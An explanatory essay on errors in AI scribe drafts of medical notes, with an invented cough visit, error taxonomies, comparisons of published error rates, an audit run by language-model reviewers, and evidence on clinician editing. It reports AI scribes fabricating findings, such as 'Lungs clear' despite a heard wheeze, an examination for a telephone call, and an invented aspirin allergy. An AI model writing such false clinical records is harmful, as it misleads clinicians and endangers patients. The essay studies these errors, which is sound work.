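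People can disagree about what "belongs in the note". *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) defines an omission as information established in the encounter but missing from the note. Taken literally, that would include the patient's holiday plans. Any usable definition has to exclude small talk, and reviewers then have to decide what else is unimportant.

Facts from the patient's record also complicate the review of a draft note. If nobody mentioned the drug or the dose during the visit, "furosemide 20 mg" looks like a fabrication to a reviewer who has only the transcript. A reviewer who also has the medication list can see where it came from, but would still need to check whether it was true on the day of the visit.

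Some errors fit none of the four definitions, such as a dose the software got wrong. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, call an incorrect response "wrong output". Their other categories are omission, addition, and irrelevant or misplaced text, which is technically correct but inappropriate in its clinical context. In one of their examples of wrong output, a draft linked the wrong test with the contrast (the dye used in some scans), which could equally count as a misattribution. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* uses the categories of accidental inclusion, accidental omission, hallucination and bias. The same mistake can therefore have different names in different studies.

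### An invented visit and its draft

The following visit is invented, and so is the draft. The patient is the one with the cough.

1. The doctor asks, "How long have you had this cough?"
2. The patient answers, "About three weeks. It's worse at night."
3. The doctor asks, "Any fever, or blood when you cough?"
4. The patient says, "No blood. I felt a bit hot the first weekend."
5. The doctor asks, "Does anyone in the family have asthma?"
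6. The patient says, "My sister. She uses a steroid inhaler."
7. The doctor listens to the chest, hears a wheeze and says only, "Deep breath. And again."
8. The doctor says, "Your X-ray was normal. This could be asthma, so let's try an inhaler."
9. The patient says, "Penicillin gave me a rash once, if that matters."
10. The doctor says, "It does, thanks. Come back in a month, or sooner if you get short of breath."

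The scribe produces this draft:

> **Subjective:** Cough for three weeks, worse at night. No blood. Uses a steroid inhaler. Denies smoking.
>
> **Objective:** Lungs clear. Chest X-ray normal.
>
> **Assessment:** Asthma.
>
> **Plan:** Start inhaler. Return in one month, or sooner if short of breath.

Most of the draft is right, but it contains at least six errors.

| Draft | Visit | Error |
|---|---|---|
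| "Uses a steroid inhaler" | The patient's sister uses one | Misattribution |
| "Denies smoking" | Nobody mentioned smoking | Fabrication |
| "Lungs clear" | The doctor heard a wheeze | Fabrication |
| "Asthma" | The doctor said it could be asthma | Unsupported inference |
| No mention of the penicillin rash | The patient mentioned it aloud | Omission |
| No mention of the wheeze | The doctor noticed it but did not say so | Omission |

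The draft also leaves out that the patient felt hot during the first weekend. One doctor might want this in the note because it points to an infection at the start, while another might consider it too vague and too long ago to matter. Whether the omission is a seventh error depends on what the doctor thinks a note about a cough should contain.

Reviewers can also disagree about where a fact has to appear. The draft could have mentioned the penicillin rash in the patient's history but left the allergy list empty. Fox and colleagues counted a fact as recorded if it appeared anywhere in the note. They cite another widely used scheme in which a fact counts as missing unless it appears in the required place. The stricter rule makes sense for allergies, because a colleague about to prescribe an antibiotic may look only at the list.

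A reviewer can't tell from the draft alone which step caused an error. The note could have attributed the steroid inhaler to the wrong person because the microphone missed "My sister", or because the language model misinterpreted "she". The reviewer would need the transcript, and perhaps the recording, to find out.

### Findings that nobody spoke aloud

The penicillin rash and the wheeze are missing from the draft for different reasons. The patient mentioned the rash, but the software left it out. The doctor never mentioned the wheeze aloud, so no language model could have found it in the transcript.

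Hossain and colleagues tried to measure how common the second situation is. They split therapists' notes from 45 rehabilitation sessions into 862 separate claims and had five language models judge whether the session transcript supported each one. A majority of the models judged that 475 claims (55%) were unsupported. These were typically about things the therapist could see and had no reason to say aloud, such as how well a patient walked or how much help the patient needed. The study also compared notes drafted by three language models. The best model's drafts contained 64% of the supported claims but only 17% of the unsupported ones.

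Those figures depend on the judgment of language models, and all the sessions took place at one site. Rehabilitation also relies more than most care on watching the patient move, so the share is probably smaller in an ordinary clinic. But most visits include some unspoken information. Andrews mentions body language and hesitation, which a clinician notices and a scribe leaves out. If a patient pauses for a long time before saying that everything is fine at home, the transcript may contain only the reassuring answer.

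The two omissions also need different remedies. A second program could compare the draft with the transcript and restore the penicillin rash, but only the doctor can add the wheeze to the note. A camera might help with some findings. Fox and colleagues cite a simulated study of medication histories in which adding video removed almost all the omissions that occurred with sound alone.

This also affects how reviewers count errors. A reviewer who compares the draft only with the transcript will find the missing rash but not the missing wheeze, and can therefore judge a draft complete when it lacks the most important physical finding.

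### Cases that are hard to classify

Two of the three products that Fox and colleagues tested wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. In one of these calls, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. The draft still had a physical examination section describing the patient's rash. The examination is a fabrication. The description presumably came from the patient, so presenting it as something the clinician saw is also a misattribution. A reviewer who checks only whether the draft describes the rash correctly might find no error, but the error matters because the next doctor will give more weight to a rash that a colleague examined than to one that a patient described by telephone.

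In another consultation, the clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that keeps the thumb still, then withdrew the idea: "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". One draft recorded "Thumb spica applied". Fox and colleagues could not place this error in any published category, because the clinician did mention the device and the software treated a withdrawn proposal as the final decision. It fits best as an unsupported inference, because a proposal, even one that is not withdrawn, does not show that anyone applied the splint. Another reviewer could reasonably call it a fabrication, because nobody applied one. Two products made this mistake, but only in this one consultation, so its frequency is unknown.

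One of Andrews's patients said, "Well, I guess I could try to eat more meat for protein." Andrews's scribe wrongly inferred that the patient was vegetarian. The remark suggests that the patient eats less meat than she might, and a draft could defensibly have said that, but "vegetarian" is an unsupported inference. A reviewer whose scheme lacks that category would have to either accept the statement or call it a hallucination.

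Meijer and de Jong found "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in the draft note of a cardiology visit. The patient had described their cancer history, but cardiologists do not usually give that kind of advice. The line is a misattribution if the patient was repeating what an oncologist had said, and a fabrication if no one had given such advice. A reviewer who knows that the patient is still having chemotherapy might regard it as true but misplaced. In each case, the note makes it look to a later reader as if a cardiologist endorsed a cancer treatment.

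Disagreement is widest when a draft records a possibility as a fact. In the invented visit, "This could be asthma" became "Asthma". Fox and colleagues found similar errors with plans. One draft recorded a heart tracing as done when reception still had to arrange it, and another turned a choice between two antibiotics into two prescriptions. Both are fairly clear errors because the events had not happened. A diagnosis is harder to judge because doctors often write down a working diagnosis before they are certain, and some would see "asthma" as normal shorthand for one.

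*Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), by researchers at Augnito, which sells scribe software, argues that reviewers are often too strict about such inferences. In its example, a patient with burning pain in the upper abdomen takes antacids, and the note says "Likely PUD" (peptic ulcer disease). The paper counts this as supported even if the clinician never named the disease. The researchers had a language model review drafts of 100 visits under two rules. The average hallucination rate was 35.2% when the model had to flag anything that the transcript did not state explicitly. The rate fell to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% found by human reviewers, when the model could accept inferences that a trained clinician would draw and could consult medical reference sources.

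The strict rule flags some harmless text, such as a generic drug name in place of a brand name. But this clinician may not have drawn an inference that another trained clinician would. If the doctor was thinking of gallstones and never said so, "Likely PUD" is medically reasonable but misrepresents the doctor's assessment. The more generous rule also accepts "in no acute distress" when the patient's vital signs are normal, although that phrase usually describes how a patient looked, which a normal pulse and blood pressure do not establish. The company has a commercial interest in a rule that makes drafts look better, but the human reviewers' figure suggests that its rule is close to how people judge.

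Reviewers disagree partly because they use the note for different purposes. A likely diagnosis that nobody stated can be acceptable in a medically sensible summary, but not in a record of what the clinician thought and did that day.

### Why fluent errors are harder to see

When a dictation program misheard a word, it usually left the rest of the clinician's sentence intact. The wrong word often made no sense there, and the clinician, who had composed the sentence, could guess the right one. A reader who sees *plantenzorg* in a list of heart drugs can likewise tell that the word is wrong, even without knowing what it should be.

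Some dictation errors were less obvious. *Beyond human ears* mentions a report in which "normal vascular flow" became "no vascular flow", which led to an unnecessary procedure. The wrong phrase was grammatical and medically possible.

An ambient scribe can produce this less obvious kind of error more often, because its language model is designed to write whole sentences that are plausible and coherent. If the transcript contains a wrong word, the model can build a sensible sentence around it. Meijer and de Jong saw *nebivolol*, a blood pressure drug, become "patient rapporteert geen lol", or "patient reports no fun". In a medical note, that could pass for a slightly odd record of low mood. Fox and colleagues found a draft in which Cetraben, a skin cream, had become cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. Both are plausible treatments for itchy skin, so the reader has no reason to question the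 sentence.

Errors in a fluent draft can also make each other more believable. In the invented draft, the steroid inhaler makes the definite diagnosis of asthma look better founded, although the inhaler belongs to the patient's sister. Headings and complete sentences also make a draft look more reliable. A physical examination section looks like evidence that someone examined the patient, and an exact date suggests careful writing even when the patient said only "yesterday".

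Kuhn suggests that a note which reads as if a clinician wrote it may discourage the scrutiny needed to find such errors, and Fox and colleagues argue something similar. Both infer this from what the errors look like, and neither measured what clinicians notice. Meijer and de Jong write from experience. They were used to signing junior doctors' notes after a quick scan but found this unsafe with AI drafts, because the mistakes are not ones they would expect from a person. A senior doctor knows roughly what mistakes a tired junior colleague makes, and would not expect one to advise continuing chemotherapy in a cardiology note.

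## How often drafts are wrong, and why the counts disagree

Published error rates for AI-written medical summaries vary widely. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies in this field, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for fabrications alone. Differences between products and visits explain some of the spread. But researchers also use different denominators (notes, sentences or errors), rely on different people to look for errors, and apply different rules for whether a difference between the visit and the note counts as an error. Nearly all their figures for AI scribes are for drafts that no clinician had yet corrected.

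### Physicians checking their own drafts

During a two-month pilot in the summer of 2024, 31 physicians at UC Davis Health in California produced 7,545 drafts with an AI scribe. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports their ratings of 356 of those drafts, all from their own visits. For each draft, the physician answered a short survey about whether the software had left out anything they would have included, made anything up, or wrongly included or misattributed something from the conversation, and about bias against vulnerable groups. The physician then rated the risk of harm from each problem if nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent).

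The physicians found omissions in 18% of the drafts, fabrications in 11.5%, wrong inclusions or misattributions in 9.3% and bias in 1.1%. About a third of the drafts had at least one problem. Nineteen drafts, or 5.3%, had a problem rated 4 or 5, such as a false statement that the patient had diabetes. At that rate, a physician with twenty visits a day would receive about one such draft daily. With so few cases, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%.

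Unlike most auditors, these physicians had been in the room, so they could notice that a draft lacked a wheeze they had heard but never mentioned aloud. But they were comparing the draft with their memory, typically about four hours after the visit, and could easily overlook a missing detail that they had forgotten too. They were volunteers, and most rated fewer than the 20 drafts the project team had asked for, so the sample may not represent all the drafts.

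The published rates appear to cover only problems rated 1 or higher on the severity scale, which would leave out some errors. One of the examples rated 0 is a fabrication, in which the draft included advice about substance abuse that the clinician never gave.

### Tests with scripted visits

People often repeat that 70% of AI-drafted notes contain errors, with an average of 2.9 each. The figures come from Biro and colleagues, but the claim about the average is slightly wrong.

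Biro's team started with transcripts of 11 real outpatient visits, which a senior physician edited for clarity. A researcher read the patient's part aloud and a medical resident read the doctor's, with one of two commercial scribes running. Two residents read each script for each product, which produced 44 drafts. The residents looked for errors in the drafts, and two reviewers sorted the errors into types. They counted 127 errors in 31 of the 44 drafts (70%). That is an average of 2.9 errors across all 44 drafts, or about four in each draft that contained any.

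At UC Davis, physicians found a problem in about a third of drafts, less than half of Biro's rate. Newer software is unlikely to explain the difference, because Biro and colleagues submitted their paper in August 2024, while the UC Davis pilot was still running. Biro's residents had just read the conversation aloud and were looking for mistakes, whereas the UC Davis physicians may have seen several other patients before reviewing a draft. Biro's sample is also narrow, with four drafts per script, so a single conversation that confuses the software can noticeably raise the rate.

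*Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a Canadian test of six products, rated notes as poor, good or excellent instead of calculating an error rate. The researchers played each scribe recordings of four simulated visits. All six products wrote good to excellent notes, but none was consistently free of errors. A well-organized and nearly complete note can still contain a wrong dose. Some products wrote excellent notes from slightly faulty transcripts, while others wrote worse notes from better ones, so transcript accuracy doesn't reliably predict note quality.

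### Errors per note, per sentence and per error

The lowest published figure, 1.47%, comes from a 2025 study by Asgari and colleagues. As Fox and colleagues describe it, 50 doctors examined 12,999 sentences in notes written by language models. They found fabrications in 1.47% of the note sentences and omissions in 3.45% of the transcript sentences. It is the largest study of its kind, and Fox and colleagues point out that its authors have ties to a vendor.

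A rate of 1.47% sounds far better than the rates from UC Davis or Biro, but it is a rate per sentence. Suppose a note has 25 sentences, and each has a 1.47% chance of containing a fabrication. If the sentences are independent of each other, the chance that all 25 are free of fabrications is

0.9853²⁵ ≈ 0.69,

so about 31% of such notes would contain at least one. For notes of 10 sentences the figure would be 14%, and for notes of 50 sentences it would be 52%. Real fabrications probably cluster in the worst notes, which would lower the share of notes affected. Even so, a company could truthfully advertise a fabrication rate of 1.5% for software that puts a fabrication in a quarter of its notes.

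Asgari's two percentages can't be compared with each other either, because the 1.47% fabrication rate is a share of the sentences in the note, while the 3.45% omission rate is a share of those in the much longer transcript. If a visit has a 150-sentence transcript and a 25-sentence note, the rates work out to about five omitted sentences and 0.4 fabricated ones. That would be about 14 omissions for every fabrication, although 3.45% is only a little more than twice 1.47%.

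Some studies report each type of error as a share of all errors, which doesn't measure how often drafts are wrong. If a scribe made one error in a thousand notes and that error was an omission, omissions would make up 100% of its errors. In the UC Davis pilot, omissions made up 45% of the 142 problems that physicians reported, but only 18% of drafts had one. Problems rated 4 or 5 made up 16% of all problems and affected 5.3% of drafts.

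The number of errors per note depends on what researchers count as one error. The UC Davis survey recorded each type of error only once per draft, so a draft with five omissions counted the same as a draft with one. A 2024 study by Kernberg and colleagues found 23.6 errors per case, about eight times Biro's average. According to Fox and colleagues, Kernberg's team gave transcripts to ChatGPT-4 instead of testing a commercial scribe, and two experts scored the notes against a list of key elements. Under that method, each missing element can add an error.

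### An audit of 565 drafts

The August 2026 audit by Fox and colleagues, the source of many examples in the previous section, is the most detailed attempt to count errors in current products. It is a preprint, and AI models did almost all of the audit's reviewing.

The researchers put 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. Fifty-seven were recorded British primary care consultations between real clinicians and actors, and 45 were simulated American outpatient visits. The researchers wrote the other 40 and added details that scribes tend to get wrong to 30 of them. Two scribes used the audio. The third used a transcript and produced two versions of each note, so there were 565 drafts rather than about 426.

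The counting had three steps.

1. Claude Opus 5, a language model made by Anthropic, searched every draft twelve times. Eleven searches each looked for one known kind of failure, and one looked for anything else. Together they produced 13,678 candidate errors.
2. The same model rated the importance of each candidate, and the researchers dropped the 7,780 with the lowest ratings, leaving 5,898.
3. Two models, Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, read the full transcript and draft and tried to refute each remaining candidate. If they disagreed, a third model decided.

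The reviewing models confirmed 618 candidate errors, about one in ten. Several searches could find the same mistake, so the researchers estimate that the 618 findings correspond to about 265 distinct errors. These errors were in 177 of the 565 drafts (31.3%; 95% confidence interval, 27.0% to 35.6%).

The largest group of findings concerned allergies and medication. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible and the draft recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold a drug the patient needs. More than three-quarters of the findings met a written rubric's definition of critical, meaning that they could plausibly affect safety or what a clinician does next. The importance filter and the reviewers had already removed many minor errors, so it doesn't follow that most scribe errors are dangerous.

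Some errors arose because the scribes had no patient record to supply the patient's name, sex or visit date. When Fox and colleagues excluded invented identities and calendar dates, the share of drafts with an error fell to 24.8%. Removing 22% of the findings lowered the rate by only about a fifth, because most of the affected drafts also contained other errors. The 24.8% is not an estimate for scribes linked to an EHR, which could avoid other errors too or add new ones from an outdated record.

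The overall rate also depends on the mix of consultations. Errors appeared in 43.4% of drafts from the British recordings, 28.3% from the American visits, 18.3% from the scripts with planted traps, and 13.5% from ten scripts that one researcher wrote without knowing about the traps. The traps therefore did not inflate the overall rate. Without any of the researchers' scripts, it would have been about 37%.

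The three products had rates of 21.3%, 40.4% and 42.3%, but these rates do not reliably rank them. The product with the lowest rate was given text instead of audio, so it could not make speech-recognition errors. The order of the other two reverses when the invented identities and dates are excluded.

Clinicians checked only a small part of this work. A physician among the authors reviewed 21 of the confirmed findings, without knowing which candidates the models had confirmed, and agreed with 20. A clinician with no other role in the study reviewed 12 others and agreed with all of them. That suggests few false alarms among the 618. But the two clinicians also reviewed 13 candidates that the models had rated important and then rejected, and they judged all 13 to be genuine errors. Either the models were rejecting real errors, or clinicians tend to agree that a possible error is real when asked.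 Because the clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, this check can't show which explanation is right.

The researchers work at Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI, so they have a commercial interest in convincing hospitals that scribes need careful evaluation. They did not use Composo's products in the audit, and they published their instructions, the models' verdicts and the supporting transcript quotations. Other researchers can repeat the method, but they can't fully check the original result because the scribe products are anonymous and the drafts are not public.

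### Changing only the review instruction

Fox and colleagues then tested how much of the error rate came from their own review standard. They took 115 drafts, about a fifth of the total, and the 1,295 candidate errors in them that had passed the importance filter. Claude Opus 5 reviewed these candidates again with the same transcripts, drafts and settings but a different instruction.

The original instruction told the model to reject a candidate error when in doubt, or if there was any defensible reason to do so. Such reasons included that the draft had made a justified clinical inference, followed a normal documentation convention or got something clinically unimportant wrong. The new instruction told the model to judge as an informal reviewer would before signing, and to keep a candidate error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected, even if it was minor or arguable.

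The model confirmed 9.3% of the suspected errors with the skeptical instruction and 79.0% with the inclusive one. These are shares of suspected errors, so 79.0% does not mean that the scribes were wrong 79% of the time. The table also shows how the instruction affected the share of drafts with at least one confirmed error, and includes the other reviewers' results.

| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates confirmed | Drafts with a confirmed error |
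|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, skeptical | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, skeptical | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, with a third to settle disagreements, skeptical | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, inclusive | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Every row uses the same drafts. Replacing one skeptical reviewer with another doubled the share of drafts counted as having an error, and changing the instruction raised that share to nearly all. Combining the two models gave almost the same result as Claude Opus 5 alone, partly because the third model agreed with Claude Opus 5 in most cases where the two differed.

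The inclusive review kept all 134 candidates that the combined reviewers had confirmed under the skeptical instruction in this sample, and added 889 more. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what counts as an error, and much less about what happened in the visit. In the invented example of the patient with the cough, reviewers following either instruction would presumably confirm "Denies smoking" as an error, because nobody had mentioned smoking. A skeptical reviewer could accept "Asthma" as shorthand for a working diagnosis and dismiss the missing detail about feeling hot as unimportant, while an inclusive reviewer might want both corrected.

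The choice of instruction affects some types of error much more than others. In the full audit, the skeptical reviewers confirmed 32.2% of candidate dose or measurement errors and 24.6% of candidate fabrications. They confirmed 6.1% of candidates from the search for omissions and 4.5% of those for a plan or possibility written as done or definite. A reviewer can look up a dose in the transcript but must judge whether a missing fact belonged in the note, and the skeptical reviewers resolve doubt in the draft's favor. The difference was largest for text under the wrong heading. In the sample of 115 drafts, the skeptical reviewers confirmed 4.3% of those candidates and the inclusive review confirmed 88.5%.

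This helps to explain why studies disagree about omissions. Omissions made up 83% of errors for one of Biro's products, 54% for the other, and 86.3% in Kernberg's study, but only 23.1% of the findings that Fox and colleagues confirmed. If the skeptical reviewers had confirmed omissions as readily as fabrications, omissions would have been the largest category in the audit too. The rule that a fact may appear anywhere in the note accounted for about a quarter of a sample of 40 rejected omissions. The gap between studies can nearly disappear when they count the share of drafts with omissions. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of drafts, close to the 18% at UC Davis.

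Some of the variation comes from the products themselves rather than the review standard. In Biro's study, the same people reviewed both products in the same way, and the omission shares still differed by 29 percentage points. A clinician who switches to another scribe may therefore have to look for different kinds of mistakes.

In two studies by vendors' researchers, the measured error rate also depended on the review standard. Augnito's more generous rule for clinical inferences, described in the previous section, cut the measured fabrication rate to about a quarter. Fox and colleagues also cite a 2026 preprint by Bergman and colleagues, who all work for the vendor whose product they evaluated. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while clinicians reviewing the same notes without automated help found errors in 6.2%. In another preprint by Bergman's team, ten clinicians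 judged whether flagged errors were genuine, and their agreement was only fair. Clinicians also apply different standards, so counts can differ even when all the reviewers are human.

Fox and colleagues do not claim that either instruction gives the true error rate, and there may not be a single true rate. A hospital that wants to know how often a scribe makes clear and consequential mistakes has reason to prefer the skeptical instruction. A clinician who wants to know how often a draft needs editing would learn more from the inclusive one, which is closer to reading a note before signing it. Under the inclusive instruction, almost every draft in the sample needed at least one correction.

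Differing review standards also make it hard to tell whether scribes are improving. UC Davis physicians found problems in about 32% of drafts in 2024, and the 2026 audit found errors in 31.3%. These rates are hard to compare because the physicians worked from memory, while the models that did the audit had complete transcripts and instructions to reject whatever they could. The software may have improved a great deal or hardly at all. To find out, researchers would need to run old and new versions on the same visits and apply the same standard to both.

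### Notes written without AI

An error rate for AI drafts is hard to interpret without a rate for the notes they replace. Physicians forget things, copy old text and fill in examination findings from templates, so it isn't realistic to compare AI drafts with a perfect note. The best evidence would compare AI drafts with clinicians' own notes on the same real visits, checking both against recordings under the same rule. The comparisons below fall short of that in different ways.

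Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, compared drafts from Suki, a commercial scribe, with physicians' notes on 97 real outpatient visits in five specialties. All of the authors have commercial ties to Suki. The physicians had not attended the visits and worked from the same recordings and transcripts as the software. Two clinicians scored each pair of notes without knowing which was which.

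The reviewers found fabrications in 31% of the AI drafts and 20% of the physicians' notes. The physicians' notes scored higher for accuracy and brevity, and the AI drafts scored higher for thoroughness and organization. Overall quality was almost equal, at 4.25 out of 5 for the physicians' notes and 4.20 for the AI drafts, but reviewers preferred the AI draft more often (47% against 39%).

The 20% is surprising because the physicians could replay the recording. They may have added routine phrases out of habit, such as a normal finding that nobody mentioned. The reviewers may also have counted reasonable clinical inferences as fabrications, in which case the 31% for the software probably includes some too. One physician wrote all the comparison notes in each specialty, so the result also depends heavily on how five people write. One reviewer in obstetrics and gynecology preferred the physician's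 note in 88% of cases, while one in general medicine preferred it in only 10%.

A larger group of products did worse in a study by the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals and clinics for US military veterans. According to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers, including physicians, pharmacists and nurses, wrote notes from recordings of five standardized primary care visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The AI notes scored lower than the human notes in all five cases, and lower for accuracy, thoroughness, organization and usefulness.

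That contradicts Palm's result on thoroughness and organization, even though both studies used modified versions of the same rating instrument, the PDQI-9. The recordings may partly explain the difference. According to NEJM Clinician, speakers had accents in two of the five recordings, another person or a machine was audible in the background in one, and masks muffled both voices in one. Palm and colleagues excluded recordings too poor to produce a transcript. They also tested one product, chosen by people with a stake in it, whereas the veterans' study tested 11. The instrument may also contribute to the disagreement. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study of 220 emergency department notes in which two ratings of the same note had a correlation of only 0.07, so one rater's score barely predicted another's.

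Neither study shows how often ordinary notes from a busy clinic are wrong. The human writers worked from recordings, which probably made their notes more complete than those a clinician writes from memory after a visit. But they had not seen the patients, so they missed anything a clinician would notice but not say aloud, which may have made their notes less accurate.

In their companion paper on AI checkers, Fox and colleagues examined 98 clinician-written notes from the public collections that supplied most of their consultations. Researchers often use such notes as the correct answer when they score AI drafts. Every note differed materially from the transcript of its consultation, with an average of 10.7 material differences in the British notes and 7.1 in the American ones. More than half of the differences in the British notes, counting minor ones, were missing facts. Others were errors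 or possibilities that had become certainties. In one consultation, a clinician thought the patient had "a little contusion" but recorded a definite diagnosis. Clinicians can therefore make the same kind of mistake as the invented draft about the cough, which turned "could be asthma" into "Asthma".

This 100% and the audit's 31.3% don't show that clinicians make three times as many errors as scribes, because the two studies used different standards. The review of the clinicians' notes looked for every material difference from the transcript, while the audit of the AI drafts rejected any candidate error that a reviewer could defend. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that a concise note can legitimately leave out facts that were in the transcript. A clinician who writes a two-line reminder of a visit would do badly under such a review without having made a mistake.

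The result weakens studies that treat a physician's note as the standard for accuracy. If the physician forgot to record the penicillin rash and the AI draft included it, a reviewer comparing the two would count a correct statement as an addition. If both left it out, the reviewer would find no error.

Palm's study remains the closest to a direct comparison because reviewers applied the same standard to both notes from each visit. But it compared physicians' finished notes with uncorrected AI drafts. The share of AI-drafted notes containing fabrications would fall to the physicians' rate of 20% if reviewing clinicians removed every fabrication from about a third of the affected drafts and added none of their own.

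## Whether clinicians catch the errors before they sign

Studies consistently treat AI-written notes as drafts for a person to check, as O'Kane and colleagues observe. The usual reassurance about scribes follows the same logic: drafts may err, but a clinician signs every note. That argument depends on four premises:

1. The clinician reads the draft.
2. The clinician recognizes the false statements in it.
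3. The clinician remembers what the draft leaves out.
4. The clinician corrects both kinds of error.

In the invented draft about the patient with the cough, the doctor can read "Denies smoking," realize that nobody mentioned smoking, and delete it. To restore the missing penicillin rash, the doctor has to remember a remark from the end of the visit with no reminder on the page. The signature doesn't show whether the doctor made either correction.

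### How much clinicians change

The best evidence that clinicians read drafts is that they usually change them. In the UC Davis pilot, the scribe's vendor counted the words physicians added, deleted or replaced in each note and divided the total by the finished note's word count. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports a median of 9.0%, or about 27 words in a 300-word note. Physicians left 143 notes (14.9%) unchanged. These figures cover only 960 of the pilot's 7,545 notes, because technical problems kept the vendor from supplying the rest.

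The average share of words that each physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, or from about six words to about 208 in a 300-word note.

*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a medical group in Hawaii, where clinicians rated 494 of their own drafts. They said that 21.1% needed no editing, 83.6% needed changes to less than a quarter of the text, and 2.6% needed changes to at least three-quarters of it.

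A recurring complaint in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* was that drafts needed substantial editing and proofreading, which sometimes offset the time saved. O'Kane and colleagues cite a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, about as long as physicians in the UCLA trial had spent on a whole note before they received a scribe.

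The largest set of edits comes from the University of California, Irvine. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared the draft and final versions of 71,173 note sections from 34,726 visits with 241 clinicians. Using a dictionary that pairs everyday medical terms with professional ones, such as "high blood pressure" with "hypertension", they counted both kinds of term before and after editing. An algorithm then sorted the 207 clinicians with more than ten sections each into three groups.

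| Editing profile | Clinicians | Average change in professional terms | Sections with no change in terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 175 | −19.2 | 5.5% |
| High-intensity | 28 | −142.1 | 1.7% |
| Minimal | 4 | 0 | 100% |

The researchers chose the number of profiles by telling the algorithm to form three groups. Still, the table shows that nearly all of these clinicians changed their drafts. Even the four minimal editors may have made corrections that the method missed, because it tracks only the terms in its dictionary. It would probably not detect a change from three weeks of coughing to six.

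A clinician can also edit part of a draft without reading all of it. In Hawaii, the clinicians who used the scribe most had notes averaging 6,121 characters, or roughly 1,000 words, which take a little over four minutes to read at 240 words a minute. These clinicians spent an average of 5.6 minutes on notes per appointment, so a full reading would have left less than a minute and a half for all other work on the note. They probably did not read every word of every note closely. They may have skimmed text that came from templates or the patient's record, which can be reasonable.

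### Why edits are a poor measure of corrected errors

A clinician who signs a draft unchanged may have read it and found nothing wrong. At UC Davis, physicians found no problem that risked harm in 68% of the drafts they rated, but they left only 15% of notes unedited, so they must have edited many drafts they considered free of such problems.

The number of errors in the 143 unedited notes is unknown because the study did not match the edits with the error ratings. If these notes had errors at the same rate as the rated drafts, about 46 contained some problem and about eight contained a serious one. There were no errors if physicians left a draft unedited only when it was accurate.

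The amount of editing can be a poor guide to how serious a draft's errors are. Ear, nose and throat specialists in the pilot rated 26 drafts and found no problem above the lowest severity level in any of them. But in the 21 notes from their specialty with editing data, the median share of words changed was 34.4%, the highest of any specialty. Unless those 21 drafts were unusually bad, the physicians were mostly changing text that they did not consider dangerous.

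The UC Irvine results also suggest that many edits concern style and length. Everyday terms fell by 28.1% and professional terms by 29.1% between draft and final note, so clinicians were mostly cutting text. In a small share of sections, they replaced an everyday term with its professional equivalent, such as "sugar" with "glucose", which changes the note's tone but doesn't correct any facts.

Some edits probably do restore missing information. Clinicians added an average of 9.2 professional terms to each assessment and plan, more than to any other part of the note, and this part depends most on reasoning they may not have spoken aloud. But some clinicians said in interviews about their editing that they also add such text to justify a bill. A clinician who shortens a draft by a quarter can also delete a true and important detail along with the padding.

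The share of words changed is also a poor measure of how much the corrections matter. Removing a false "has diabetes" from a 300-word note changes only 0.7% of the words. The UC Davis physician who changed an average of 1.9% of words could have corrected every error, and the one who changed 69.3% could have rewritten the prose but left in a wrong dose.

The fourth premise, that clinicians correct what they notice, is the hardest to test with these data. A clinician may see a minor mistake and leave it because fixing it isn't worth the time. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, the inclusive reviewer wanted a correction in nearly every draft, but in the other study clinicians signed 15% of notes unchanged. This suggests that clinicians apply a looser standard, though the comparison is tentative because the two studies tested different drafts.

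### Recognizing a false line and remembering a missing one

Biro and colleagues argue that omissions may be the hardest errors for clinicians to find. Clinicians can catch a false statement by recognizing that it is wrong, but to catch an omission they have to recall the missing detail unaided. In one of the paper's examples, the draft of an ear examination did not say which ear the findings referred to. A doctor reading it immediately after the visit would probably know. After several more patients, the doctor may remember the infection but not the side.

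Such delays are common. At UC Davis, physicians began a quarter of their reviews more than 21 hours after the visit, by which time they may have seen a full day of other patients.

Clinicians also need some memory of the visit to recognize a false statement, and a plausible statement can distort that memory. A doctor who asks almost every patient about smoking may read "Denies smoking" and assume that the question came up. A doctor who heard a wheeze an hour ago is more likely to notice that "Lungs clear" is wrong. The easiest errors to recognize are those that would not fit any visit of that kind, such as the advice to continue chemotherapy that Meijer and de Jong caught in a cardiology draft. Published examples tend to be of this kind, partly because clinicians can describe only the errors they noticed.

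Biro and colleagues did not test their explanation, and a second study by Biro's team, also from 2025, seems at first to contradict it. The researchers planted errors in AI-drafted text and asked physicians to review it, which is a good way to measure detection because the number of errors is known. According to Fox and colleagues, physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each.

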